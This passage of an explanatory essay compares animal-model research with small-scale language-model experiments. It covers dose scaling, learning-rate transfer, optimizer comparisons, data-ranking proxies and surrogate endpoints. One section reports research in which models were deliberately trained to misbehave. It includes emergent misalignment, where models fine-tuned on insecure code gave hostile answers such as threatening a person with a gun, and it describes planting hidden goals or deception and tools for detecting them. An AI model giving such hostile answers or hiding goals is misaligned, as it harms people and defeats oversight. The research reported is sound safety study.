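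The argument is strongest for documents that appear once, well before the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning may be a closer match to pretraining for documents that are repeated, or that appear so late that the model has little time to forget them. Some documents have many copies on the web, and developers sometimes deliberately repeat a scarce source, as Wang and Kanamori did in their experiments.

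Researchers can sometimes avoid the substitution. They can prepare a set of test documents, called canaries, add a random half to a real pretraining run, and compare the model's behaviour on the two halves. The half left out serves as a control group within the same run. König and colleagues warn that all the documents change the same parameters, so training on one canary may affect the result for another. In some experiments, adding canaries also lowered the model's accuracy by up to 5%.

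### Models trained to misbehave

Researchers also use short training runs to deliberately make models misbehave. They call the result a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of other species. The planted behaviour might be deception, a hidden goal, or a harmless habit that is easy to recognise. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can check whether an inspection method finds it or a remedy removes it.

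In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws. The model then gave hostile answers, some about harming people, to unrelated questions, although its new training data contained nothing of the kind. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A single example was enough to show that narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour, but not how often it does.

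Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models of 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code, using two random seeds, and made comparison versions trained on secure code. The models then completed 240 sentences, and another language model scored the completions. One sentence was about what the model would do if someone betrayed its trust. The version of the largest model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

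GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the 12 open models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, did so with both seeds. Three more became misaligned with one seed. The effect was generally stronger in larger models (a correlation of 0.67), mainly because of those above 200 billion parameters. A researcher who had tried only small models would probably have concluded that training on insecure code doesn't cause misalignment.

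The training data mattered as much as the size. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became misaligned by the same measure. Some of the test sentences concern safety and harm, so a model could score badly partly by repeating what it had just learned. But this probably doesn't explain the whole effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports data. On 168 prompts from outside those subjects, 27% to 35% of their answers were misaligned.

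Schreiber and Goldstein also tested stopping the fine-tuning earlier as a remedy. They saved each model at regular intervals and looked for the last version that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. In five of the seven runs that had ended in misalignment, this version had already learned at least 90% of the insecure coding task. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long.

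That conclusion is too broad. A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real, and with the medical data, stopping early never both prevented the misalignment and kept 90% of the task. When given prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, one of the two large models behaved like its secure-code counterpart after early stopping, but the other behaved like the fully trained, misaligned version. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes early stopping as removing the problem in one model and only suppressing it in the other.

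Other researchers use model organisms to find out whether a training method might make misbehaviour worse. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) builds four kinds. One is trained on conversations in which the user always gives a correct answer and the model confirms it. The researchers then test whether it also confirms wrong answers. This training is closer to how a fault might arise by accident, since every example is acceptable by itself.

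### Whether planted behaviour resembles natural behaviour

A remedy or inspection method that works on a model organism may still fail on a model that developed the same behaviour during ordinary training. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a behaviour matters in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They made 61 model organisms from two models with about 1 billion parameters each, and gave each organism one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions.

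Szablewski and colleagues planted each quirk in seven ways. Six added it to a finished model, and the seventh worked it into the data for a normal stage of training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They adjusted the training so that the versions of each quirk appeared about equally often, since a stronger quirk might be easier to find.

The researchers then tried several tools for finding hidden behaviour in a model's internal activity. One of them, an activation oracle, is a second language model trained to describe that activity in words. With its help, an automated investigator identified the quirk 41% of the time on average across the trained models, but 11% of the time for those that had acquired the quirk during the normal training stage.

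Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the data used to add a quirk to a finished model has an unnatural style, which may make the quirk easier to find. If so, the tools partly detect traces of the artificial training, much as some drugs may have treated infections in the ALS mice and not the ALS itself. One of the other tools, however, found the Italian food preference more easily in the version with normal training than in some other versions. Researchers had also expected that mixing unrelated text into the training data would hide the traces, but it made the quirks harder to find in some cases and easier in others.

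Artificial training can also make a behaviour harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 published 2-billion-parameter models that used a hidden rule to decide whether to buy a car. The original researchers had trained them to answer only yes or no, which had made them worse at ordinary conversation. When Wang and colleagues retrained them on pairs of better and worse answers, most of the lost ability returned. One inspection tool also became better at recovering the rule in the models whose general abilities improved most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some searches fail because the training damaged the model.

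Either result is therefore hard to interpret. A tool that finds a planted behaviour may have found traces of the planting, and one that misses it might have succeeded in an undamaged model. Researchers have rarely collected the data needed to tell. Wang and colleagues reviewed 11 earlier projects and found that all measured how often the planted behaviour appeared, but none fully reported whether the model could still hold a normal conversation.

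To limit the damage, they recommend blending the altered model with the original:

W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_altered

W stands for the model's parameters, and q is a number between 0 and 1. When q is 0, the model is unchanged, and when q is 1, it has the full effect of the extra training. A value in between may keep most of the planted behaviour while restoring some of the lost abilities, like breeding ALS mice with fewer copies of the faulty gene.

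A model organism can stay close to the original model and still be unrealistic. A model that became deceptive during ordinary training might differ from an honest one in many ways, and blending could remove those differences. Szablewski and colleagues used a method closer to ordinary training, but they still wrote or selected the data to produce a particular quirk, and they changed only one stage of training. They also acknowledge that their models are probably too small to show more sophisticated behaviour.

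Stroke researchers can at least examine patients to see how they differ from the animals. Language models sometimes become deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour, so researchers could try the same inspection tools on those models. But to measure how well the tools work, they would need another way to find out what each model was hiding.

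## Drug doses, laboratory conditions and hyperparameters

An experiment can use the right species and a realistic disease and still mislead because of its settings. A dose that suits a mouse is wrong for a person, and a learning rate that suits a small model is often wrong for a large one. Both fields have rules for adjusting these numbers to size. Researchers hold many other settings fixed, such as the animals' cages or the batch size, so that every candidate is tested under the same conditions, but the result may then hold only under those conditions.

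### From a mouse's dose to a person's

Researchers usually state drug doses in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A person who took the same dose per kilogram as a mouse would often get far too much, because small animals use energy faster for their weight than large ones do and usually clear drugs faster too.

FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials for Therapeutics* (2005), which the agency still lists as final guidance, instead treats doses as equivalent when they are equal per square metre of body surface. Each species has a conversion factor, k:

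human dose = animal dose × k_animal / k_human

The factor for converting a dose in mg/kg to mg per square metre of body surface is 3 for mice, 6 for rats, 12 for macaques, 20 for dogs and 37 for adult humans. A dose of 100 mg/kg in a mouse is therefore 300 mg per square metre, which is equivalent to 300/37, or about 8 mg/kg, in a person. A 60 kg person would take roughly 490 mg, compared with 6,000 mg if the mouse's dose per kilogram were used unchanged.

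Drug developers use the conversion to find a safe first dose for healthy volunteers. They convert the highest dose that caused no significant harm in each species, and normally take the lowest result. If those doses were 50 mg/kg in rats and 10 mg/kg in dogs (invented numbers), the human equivalents would be 8.1 and 5.4 mg/kg, so the developers would use the figure from the dogs. Dividing it by a safety factor, normally 10, gives a first dose of at most 0.54 mg/kg.

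The evidence for using surface area comes mainly from cancer drugs. Studies in 1966 and 1970 found that toxic doses in animals correlated with the highest doses people could tolerate, once the researchers expressed both per square metre. Surface area grows roughly as weight to the power 0.67, but later analyses of the same drugs found that a power of 0.75 fitted better. The general formula is

human dose = animal dose × (animal weight / human weight)^(1 − b)

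where b is the power. For a 20-gram mouse and a 60-kilogram person, 100 mg/kg becomes about 7 mg/kg if b is 0.67 and 13.5 mg/kg if b is 0.75. (The standard factors, which also allow for body shape, give 8.) FDA kept 0.67 because it leads to lower and therefore safer first doses, and because no data showed which power works best for doses that cause no harm.

A cautious rule for safety is a poor guide to how much of the drug patients need. A trial that gives too little may make a useful drug look ineffective. Under the guidance, researchers use other methods to choose an effective dose, and they normally raise the dose step by step during Phase I, which gives them a chance to correct a conversion error.

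Surface area is also the wrong basis for some drugs. The irritation a cream causes depends on the amount applied per area of skin, whatever the animal's size. For very large proteins delivered into a blood vessel, the guidance recommends comparing doses per kilogram. These proteins include antibodies such as TGN1412, so the 500-fold margin between the monkeys' dose and the volunteers' followed the usual method. Converting by surface area would still have left a margin of about 160-fold, and no margin could account for the receptor missing from some of the monkeys' cells.

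The guidance gives another example of a difference that no conversion factor can fix. Certain antisense drugs, which are short strands of modified genetic material, activate a part of the immune system called complement in monkeys and people but not in rodents, so developers normally base the first human dose on monkeys, even if rodent data would give a lower one. A 2018 review, *Dose translation between laboratory animals and human in preclinical and clinical phases*, lists metabolism, receptors and life span as factors to consider besides surface area.

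### Why wider models need smaller learning rates

The learning rate needs a similar correction. A layer of a language model calculates each number in its output by multiplying each number in a list of inputs by a parameter and adding up the products. The length of the input list is the layer's width. Most developers train with an optimizer called Adam, usually in a variant called AdamW. Adam rescales its updates so that one step moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate, η, however wide the layer is.

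In a wider layer, more of these small movements contribute to each output. They mostly don't cancel, because the optimizer derives them from the layer's own inputs, and similar inputs make them push the output in the same direction. One step therefore changes an output by about

η × width × typical size of an input

With inputs of about 1, a learning rate of 0.004 and a width of 256, the change is 0.004 × 256, or about 1. If the developer widens the layer to 4,096 and keeps the same rate, the change is about 16, which could easily make training unstable. Dividing the rate by 16, to 0.00025, brings the change back to about 1.

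This reasoning is part of the maximal update parametrization, or μP, which Yang and Hu proposed in 2021. It sets the learning rate and the starting parameters so that each training step changes every layer's output as much as possible without the change growing as the model gets wider. This allows hyperparameter transfer, in which developers look for the best learning rate on a narrow model and use μP to convert it for a wide one.

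The correct conversion depends on the layer and the optimizer. With Adam, a layer's learning rate should be inversely proportional to its number of inputs. The first layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, has one input for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary doesn't grow with the model, so this layer's rate stays the same. Muon, a newer optimizer, controls the overall size of each layer's update. Its learning rate depends on the square root of the ratio of outputs to inputs. That ratio is 1 when a layer has equal numbers of both, so the rate for such a layer should not change with width.

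In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested these rules for several optimizers. They found the best learning rate for models of width 128 and used it for models up to 32 times wider, either unchanged or converted by μP. The converted rates consistently gave a lower loss. A related rule for depth, which also scales down what each layer adds to the model's running calculation, worked for models of 3 to 192 layers.

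μP has a better theoretical basis than the surface-area rule, since the arithmetic of the network is fully known and that of a body is not. But it describes an infinitely wide model trained for a fixed number of steps with a fixed batch size. Real models have a finite width, and developers usually train larger ones for longer. In some of the tests by Qiu and colleagues, the best learning rate still drifted as the models grew, and for an optimizer called SOAP the theory failed from the first steps. They could largely correct this by dividing each layer's parameters into blocks of fixed size, or by measuring each update and rescaling it.

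They also warn that an earlier, larger study with Adam found that μP can set the learning rate considerably too high. They suggest that developers may need to fit a correction to the rule when width changes more than tenfold. Drug researchers are similarly unsure whether the power in their conversion rule should be 0.67 or 0.75. This uncertainty matters most when the difference in size is large, which is also when a conversion rule is most useful.

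The learning rate also depends on batch size, which μP assumes stays the same. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained with twice the learning rate of the 7-billion-parameter one, although the width rule alone would suggest a lower rate, but its batches were also twice as large.

### Whether faster optimizers lose their advantage in larger models

Training the larger model with the wrong learning rate can make a real improvement appear to shrink as models get larger. Researchers disagree about whether this has happened with optimizers.

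AdamW scales the update to each parameter separately. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo treat a layer's parameters as a matrix and adjust them together. Researchers have reported that such optimizers, and some others, train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. A speedup of 1.4 means that AdamW would need 1.4 times as much training to reach the same loss.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026; first version September 2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 20 to 160 tokens per parameter. For each optimizer, they changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and stopped when no change did. They ran this search for six combinations of model size and data, then retuned only the most sensitive hyperparameters for six more.

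This work was necessary partly because many earlier comparisons had used a poorly tuned AdamW, and partly because different optimizers need different hyperparameters. One of these is weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. The optimizer Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so giving both the same value would put at least one at a disadvantage.

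No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the advantage shrank as the models grew. Matrix-based optimizers such as Muon were roughly 1.4 times as fast at 130 million parameters, 1.3 times at the next sizes up and 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At 1.2 billion, their lower loss no longer brought better benchmark results. After the longest training runs, models trained with AdamW averaged 67.15 on ten benchmarks and those trained with Muon averaged 66.98. Wen and colleagues fitted scaling laws to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would end slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters if both trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

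Qiu and colleagues suspected that the hyperparameters for the larger models were to blame. They trained models with 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using shapes from the same benchmark, on 20 tokens per parameter. They tuned every optimizer thoroughly at the smallest size. For the larger models, they scaled the learning rate with μP and the weight decay inversely with width. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo were all about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at every size.

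When Qiu and colleagues kept the learning rate and weight decay the same at every model size, Muon's advantage disappeared rapidly. When they gave Muon the conversion that suits AdamW, which lowers both settings as the model gets wider, its speedup at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1. A researcher could easily make that mistake, since the conversion is correct for the optimizer that most people use. To check their own rules, Qiu and colleagues doubled and halved the converted settings for the larger models, and neither change lowered the loss.

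Small mistakes in tuning matter so much here because the loss falls very slowly as training compute increases. Suppose it is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the compute, a rate that Qiu and colleagues take from earlier research. For small changes,

relative change in compute ≈ relative change in loss / 0.05

A 2% difference in loss then corresponds to about a 40% difference in compute. The whole disputed speedup therefore amounts to only about 2% of the loss, and a slightly wrong learning rate could hide it.

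Wen and colleagues fitted curves to the best settings for models of up to 520 million parameters and extended them to 1.2 billion, rather than reusing the small models' settings. When they checked the predicted settings for AdamW against a full search at the larger size, the loss was within 0.003, or roughly 0.1%, of the best. By the formula above, that gap is equivalent to about 2% of the compute. If the predictions were less accurate for Muon, its true speedup at that size would be higher than 1.1. But poor extrapolation could not explain the earlier fall from 1.4 to 1.3, because they tuned the optimizers directly at those sizes.

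Differences in batch size and training length don't easily explain the disagreement either. Wen and colleagues used larger batches, which should help matrix-based optimizers, and in their smaller models the speedup grew with longer training. Both differences should have raised their estimates, but they were lower than the other group's. The two groups also used different training text, and neither tested whether that mattered.

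A third comparison produced another ranking. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained about 2,900 models and found that AdEMAMix and MARS, two relatives of AdamW, did best at 720 million parameters. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to batch size in the smaller experiments and to learning rates in the larger ones. For models of around 720 million parameters, Wen and colleagues preferred learning rates of 0.004 to 0.008. Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002, partly carried over from smaller models.

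Training length can also change the ranking of optimizers. Wen and colleagues found that Muon was best for shorter training, but SOAP overtook it at 160 tokens per parameter or more. Optimizers can rank differently in a long run stopped early than in a completed short run, because developers lower the learning rate toward the end of training and the optimizers' loss curves can cross as they do so.

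Qiu and colleagues' experiments show that the wrong conversion can make a real advantage vanish, so any report of a fading speedup is doubtful unless the researchers also show that they tuned the large models well. The experiments don't show that the advantage lasts at the size of the most advanced models. The benchmark shapes range in width from 512 to 1,536, so the conversion had to work over only a threefold change, well within the tenfold range where Qiu and colleagues are confident in it.

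Developers have used Muon for much larger models. They trained Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, with a variant of it. This shows that the optimizer can work at that size, but without a second run using AdamW, nobody can tell how much compute it saved. Researchers are also still studying how to scale Muon correctly. *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (Zhao, 2026) argues that earlier methods either satisfy μP's conditions only at the start of training or need compute-heavy corrections throughout. Zhao's method avoids most of those corrections for moderately wide models, but may need some of them again in very wide ones.

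A drug trial could mislead in the same way if the drug worked in mice but researchers gave patients too little of it. They might then blame the failure on the difference between species when the real cause was the dose. Scaling laws don't protect developers from this kind of mistake, because if the learning rate becomes less suitable with each increase in model size, the fitted curve will include the growing error and extend it to larger models.

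### Identical mice and local results

Animal researchers try to keep everything except the treatment the same. They often use inbred mice, which are almost genetically identical, choose animals of the same age, and give them the same food, cages and handling. Textbooks recommend this because similar mice respond more alike, so researchers need fewer of them to detect an effect.

A treatment may work differently in a different strain, cage or building. A standardised experiment measures the effect under its own conditions but does not show how much that effect would change elsewhere. Some researchers use the term "standardisation fallacy" for the belief that standardisation makes results reproducible.

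In one experiment, Crabbe and colleagues tried to make conditions identical in three laboratories. According to the 2012 review *Can animal data predict human outcome?*, the mice came from the same supplier on the same day, and the experimenters even wore the same kind of gloves. The mice still behaved differently depending on the laboratory.

Purdue University's *Mice and men should have more in common in clinical trials* (2009) describes how Helene Richter, Joseph Garner and Hanno Würbel measured the consequences. They reanalysed published data on the behaviour of three strains of mice, covering three laboratories, two types of cage and three different times, which made 18 versions of the same experiment. Within these standardised versions, they found nearly ten times as many false positives as chance would produce. A false positive here was an apparent difference between two strains that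 should not have been there.

They then regrouped the same data, taking one mouse of each strain from each environment, and the number of false positives fell to the level expected by chance. A likely reason is that all the mice in one version of the experiment share the same influences. If one strain finds an experimenter's smell more stressful than another strain does, every comparison in that room will show a difference, and adding mice will only make the difference look more certain.

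Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples*, examined the problem in tests of treatments. They began with 50 published experiments on cooling rodents after a stroke. On average, cooling reduced the infarct by 47.8%, and they took this as the true effect. They then simulated new experiments with 24 animals each, using the averages and spreads that the published experiments had reported. Some simulated experiments drew all their animals from one laboratory, and others divided the same number among two, three or four. Repeating this 100,000 times gave the following results:

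| Laboratories | 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect | Experiments that missed the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 18% |
| 2 | 73% | 14% |
| 3 | 83% | 13% |
| 4 | 87% | 13% |

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true effect 95% of the time. With one laboratory it did so less than half the time, and increasing the number of animals made this worse. The reason is that the estimate has two sources of error:

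variance of the estimate = τ²/k + 4σ²/N

Here τ measures how much the effect varies between laboratories, k is the number of laboratories, σ measures how much individual animals vary, and N is the total number of animals, half of them treated. Adding animals reduces only the second term, which comes from variation between individual animals. Suppose τ is 20 percentage points and σ is 30. With 24 animals in one laboratory, the typical error is about 23 points. Using 96 animals in that laboratory reduces it to 21, while dividing the original 24 among four laboratories reduces it to 16.

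The confidence interval from one laboratory reflects only the second term, so it is half as wide with 96 animals as with 24. The estimate is slightly better with 96, but the interval is much too narrow and misses the true effect more often. Voelkl and colleagues are referring to these intervals when they call the larger single-laboratory experiments less accurate.

The researchers repeated the simulation for 12 other treatments for stroke, heart attack and breast cancer, using 440 experiments in all. Using more laboratories always made the intervals more reliable, but it could also cause very small experiments to miss more benefits. With only 12 animals for the cooling treatment, spreading them over three laboratories raised the share of missed benefits from 30% to 36%.

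These simulations probably overstate how much a planned experiment would gain from using several laboratories. The published experiments used different strains, sometimes different species, and different procedures, and a joint project would remove some of those differences. The average of published results may also exaggerate the true effect.

Using several laboratories is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to create enough variety within a single one. In *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior*, Richter, Garner and colleagues (2011) had six laboratories each test 64 mice of two strains. The mice's ages and the objects in their cages were kept the same in half of the tests and varied in the other half. Varying them tended to make the laboratories' results more alike, but too weakly to overcome the large differences between laboratories.

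A later project also used six laboratories and varied where the mice had been bred. *Using mice from different breeding sites fails to improve replicability of results* reports that this did not bring the laboratories' results closer together, probably because the breeding site had little influence on what they measured. Varying conditions helps only if those conditions affect the result, and animal researchers often don't know which ones do. Such conditions may include noise, smells, the microbes in the animals' guts and the person who handles the animals.

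### Identical hyperparameters and reversed rankings

Developers standardise their proxy runs in much the same way. To compare several datasets, they usually train a small model on each with the same learning rate, batch size and other hyperparameters. Any real difference in loss must then come from the data, so the comparison has internal validity. But a different learning rate might have changed which dataset came out best.

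*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* argues that this comparison answers the wrong question. Once a company has chosen its data, the people who train the large model tune the hyperparameters to suit it. The best dataset is therefore the one with the lowest loss after tuning:

best dataset = the D that minimises [min over λ of L(D, λ)]

D is a dataset, λ is a set of hyperparameters and L is the validation loss of the large model. The usual proxy experiment compares datasets at a single value of λ.

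The researchers trained models of 125 million parameters on DCLM, a large collection of web text, and on a version from which they had removed more of the repeated text. They repeated each run with three random seeds. At one ordinary learning rate, the original collection gave a lower loss and better benchmark scores. At a slightly higher rate, the version with less repetition did better on both. Running more seeds at a single learning rate could not have revealed this reversal, just as testing more mice in a single laboratory cannot show whether a result depends on that laboratory's conditions.

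A single training step shows why the order can reverse. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the optimizer moves the parameters the opposite way. In the simplest case, the change in validation loss is approximately

ΔL ≈ −η (g_val · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg

The gradient g comes from the training data and g_val from the validation text. The first-order term, g_val · g, is large when the two gradients point in a similar direction, so learning from the training data also helps with the validation text. The second-order term involves H, which describes how the slope of the validation loss changes as the parameters move. When this term is positive, a long step overshoots and loses some of the benefit. Doubling η doubles the first term but quadruples the second.

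Suppose that a training step of size η reduces the loss by 10η − 100η² with dataset A and by 8η − 60η² with dataset B (invented numbers). A reduces the loss more when steps are small, but as steps get longer, the η² term offsets a larger share of A's gain than of B's.

| | Reduction at η = 0.01 | Reduction at η = 0.08 | Largest possible reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.090 | 0.160 | 0.250 |
| B | 0.074 | 0.256 | 0.267 |

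Dataset A produces the better model at the low learning rate, and dataset B does at the high one. Both results are correct, but a developer who tested only one rate would see only one of them.

Tuning the hyperparameters for every dataset would address the problem directly but take many runs per dataset, even with small models, so the researchers recommend training the proxies with a tiny learning rate. They suggest a rate between 0.00001 and 0.000001, which is 10 to 100 times or more below the usual one. The second-order term then almost disappears, and the ranking depends mainly on the first-order term.

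They tested this on 23 data recipes. Ten were mixtures of the sources in a collection called The Pile, and six mixed higher- and lower-quality text in different proportions. Four removed repeated text with varying strictness, and three were well-known web collections. The researchers tuned the large models separately for each recipe, which helps explain why the project took more than 20,000 training runs.

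At ordinary learning rates, the rank correlation between the small models' ordering of the recipes and the tuned larger models' ordering was below 0.75. At rates well below 0.0001, it rose above 0.92 for all three families of small models. If the scores are normally distributed, these correlations correspond to decision accuracies of about 78% and 88%, so of the 253 possible pairs of recipes, at least 56 would be in the wrong order at ordinary rates and at most 31 at the lower rates.

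When the researchers picked only the few recipes that ranked highest at an ordinary learning rate, the best of them could still have a validation loss more than 0.25 higher than that of the best recipe overall. On some types of text and some benchmarks, the rankings from proxies trained at ordinary learning rates were unrelated to the correct order or tended to reverse it.

These results cast some doubt on the 80% decision accuracy in *DataDecide*, which used the same rules to set the hyperparameters for every dataset, in both small and large models. The small models may partly have predicted which data suited those rules. But the two figures for ordinary proxies, 80% and at most 78%, are close, so tuning the target models separately does not seem to make the usual method useless. The figures can't be compared more precisely because the experiments used different datasets and measures.

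The one-step formula explains why rankings reverse, but it doesn't prove that a tiny learning rate will find the best dataset. In the invented example, A does better at the low rate, but B gives the larger reduction when each dataset has its ideal rate. If the reduction is aη − bη², its largest possible value is a²/(4b), which depends on both a and b, but at a tiny rate the reduction depends almost entirely on a. The method works when the datasets with the best first-order term also tend to do best after tuning, as they did for the 23 recipes.

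The researchers also give a proof, but only for random-feature models, which are simple networks where only the final layer learns and the earlier part keeps its random starting values. The proof shows that a sufficiently wide network with a sufficiently small learning rate will very probably rank two datasets in the same order as an infinitely wide network, which stands in for a large, well-tuned model. Every layer learns in a real language model, so the proof supports the idea but doesn't guarantee it.

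The largest target model in the experiments had 1 billion parameters. All models saw each piece of text only once, so the results don't show how often to repeat a scarce source, a decision for which Wang and Kanamori found that small and larger models led to different choices. The method also ranks only datasets, so a developer still has to find good hyperparameters for the target run, with μP or another technique. The researchers would eventually prefer to choose data and hyperparameters together.

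Animal researchers and developers need different remedies because they want to predict different things. Doctors will give a drug to many kinds of patients in many hospitals, so an average over varied conditions is useful. A target run uses one set of hyperparameters, which the developers choose to suit the data. They have no reason to prefer a dataset that does fairly well at every learning rate to one that does best at the rate they will use. Developers also have the advantage of knowing all their settings. In these experiments, the learning rate affected the rankings more than batch size, weight decay or the number of tokens per parameter, so a developer who has compute for only a few extra runs should vary the learning rate first.

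A tiny learning rate makes the choice of validation text more important. The researchers explain that the ranking then depends mainly on how closely the training data resembles that text, as measured by the model. If the validation text is mostly encyclopedia articles, the method will tend to favour similar data, even if the developers want a model that writes good code.

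## Surrogate endpoints: lab markers, validation loss and small benchmarks

A heart trial may need thousands of patients and several years to show whether a drug prevents deaths, but a blood test can show within weeks whether it has changed their cholesterol. Cholesterol is then a surrogate endpoint, a quick or cheap measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome that matters. Infarct volume is a surrogate in stroke experiments, as validation loss is in model training.

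Differences in species, disease and dose make predictions less reliable because the test is run in a different system from the one being predicted. A surrogate endpoint can mislead even when it is measured in the right patients or the full-size model, because it is not the outcome that matters.

### How a marker can improve while patients get worse

Researchers usually choose a marker, such as a blood level or a heart rhythm, because patients with a better reading tend to live longer. That correlation may exist only because something else affects both the marker and survival. Damaged heart muscle, for example, can cause both extra heartbeats and sudden death. In that case, a drug that stopped the extra beats but left the muscle damaged would not prevent the deaths.

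Even if the marker does affect survival, a drug may do other things besides changing it. In the simplest case, the effects add up:

total effect = a × b + c

Here a is how much the treatment changes the marker, b is how much the outcome changes per unit change in the marker, and c is the treatment's effect on the outcome through every route that bypasses the marker.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 1,000 heart patients would die within a year without treatment. A drug removes ten extra beats an hour from the average patient, so a is −10. Each extra beat an hour causes one death among the 1,000 patients, so b is 1 and this route prevents ten deaths. But the drug also disturbs the heart's electrical signals in another way, which kills 25 patients, so c is 25. The total effect is

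−10 × 1 + 25 = 15

That is 15 additional deaths. Fifty-five patients die instead of 40, although their heart rhythms look better.

Extra beats do cause deaths in this example, and a study of untreated patients could correctly show that those with fewer beats live longer. It could not detect the 25 deaths, because none of its patients take the drug. Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves a marker, and a better marker is associated with better health, but the treatment still does harm.

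In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out what would rule this out. As *Informed decision-making*, a review of statistical methods for judging surrogates, recounts, Prentice wanted a surrogate to "yield unambiguous information about differential treatment effects on the true endpoint". A test of whether a drug affects the marker should also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. The main condition is

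λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S)

where λ is the patient's risk of death (or another outcome) at time t, S is the marker's history up to then, and Z is the patient's treatment group. Once doctors know the marker readings, learning which treatment the patient had should not change their estimate of the risk. The marker must also predict the outcome, and a treatment's effect on the marker must change the average risk.

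In the equation above, c must be zero and b must be nonzero. The invented drug fails the first condition because, of two patients with the same number of extra beats, the one taking the drug is in more danger. A company that only wants to know whether a drug helps or harms could accept a weaker condition, that c is too small to reverse the sign of a × b.

Both conditions are hard to check because researchers need a trial that measured both the marker and the outcome, and they use a surrogate to avoid running such a trial. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a reporting guideline, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

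Even with such a trial, comparing treated and untreated patients who have the same reading can be unfair. The treated patients may have needed the drug to reach that reading, so they may have been sicker to begin with. The drug can then falsely seem to do harm by a route other than the marker. According to *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, the statistical model behind the criteria doesn't account for common causes of the marker and the outcome, such as how sick patients were at the start.

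The result can also depend on the details of the analysis. In *Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation with Causal Mediation*, Hoefen, Flanders and colleagues (2026) used a trial of the Alzheimer's drug solanezumab to estimate how much of the drug's effect on mental decline passed through amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain. The estimate was close to zero, as they expected, since the drug hadn't helped. But some reasonable choices of measure and method gave confidence intervals up to 17 times as wide as others.

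### Heart-rhythm drugs and torcetrapib

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) used extra heartbeats as its marker. People who have many extra beats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats. The trial tested whether suppressing them would reduce deaths from arrhythmia (abnormal heart rhythm).

The patients had suffered a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review. Doctors had also confirmed before randomisation that drug treatment could suppress the extra beats, so the marker responded to treatment in everyone who took part.

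Of the 1,498 patients, 755 received encainide or flecainide and 743 received a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 on placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch's summary of the final results. Arrhythmia killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The organisers had already stopped this part of the trial because of the deaths.

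The simplest explanation is that the drugs set off fatal arrhythmias through a mechanism that did not depend on the extra beats. CAST can't show whether suppressing the beats helped, because the death counts measure only the drugs' total effect. According to the review, doctors later applied the result too widely, to patients with heart conditions the trial had not covered.

Torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug, improved two markers by raising high-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol and lowering low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol. People with more HDL cholesterol tend to have less heart disease, and people with more LDL cholesterol tend to have more. Torcetrapib blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to other particles in the blood. Tall (2007) notes in *CETP inhibitors to increase HDL cholesterol levels* that people who inherit a lack of this protein have high HDL.

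In the main trial, 15,067 people at high risk of cardiovascular disease took either torcetrapib with atorvastatin, an established cholesterol drug, or atorvastatin alone. After a year, torcetrapib had raised HDL by about 72% and lowered LDL by about 25%. But patients taking it had more heart attacks and other cardiovascular events, and Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006. By then 82 patients taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the control group. Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007) reports that a month earlier, the trial's safety board had seen no reason to stop.

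Daniel Rader, a cardiovascular specialist and senior author of the first published paper on torcetrapib, told the medical research journal JCI that there had been legitimate doubts about whether the drug would help much. He had not expected it to increase deaths.

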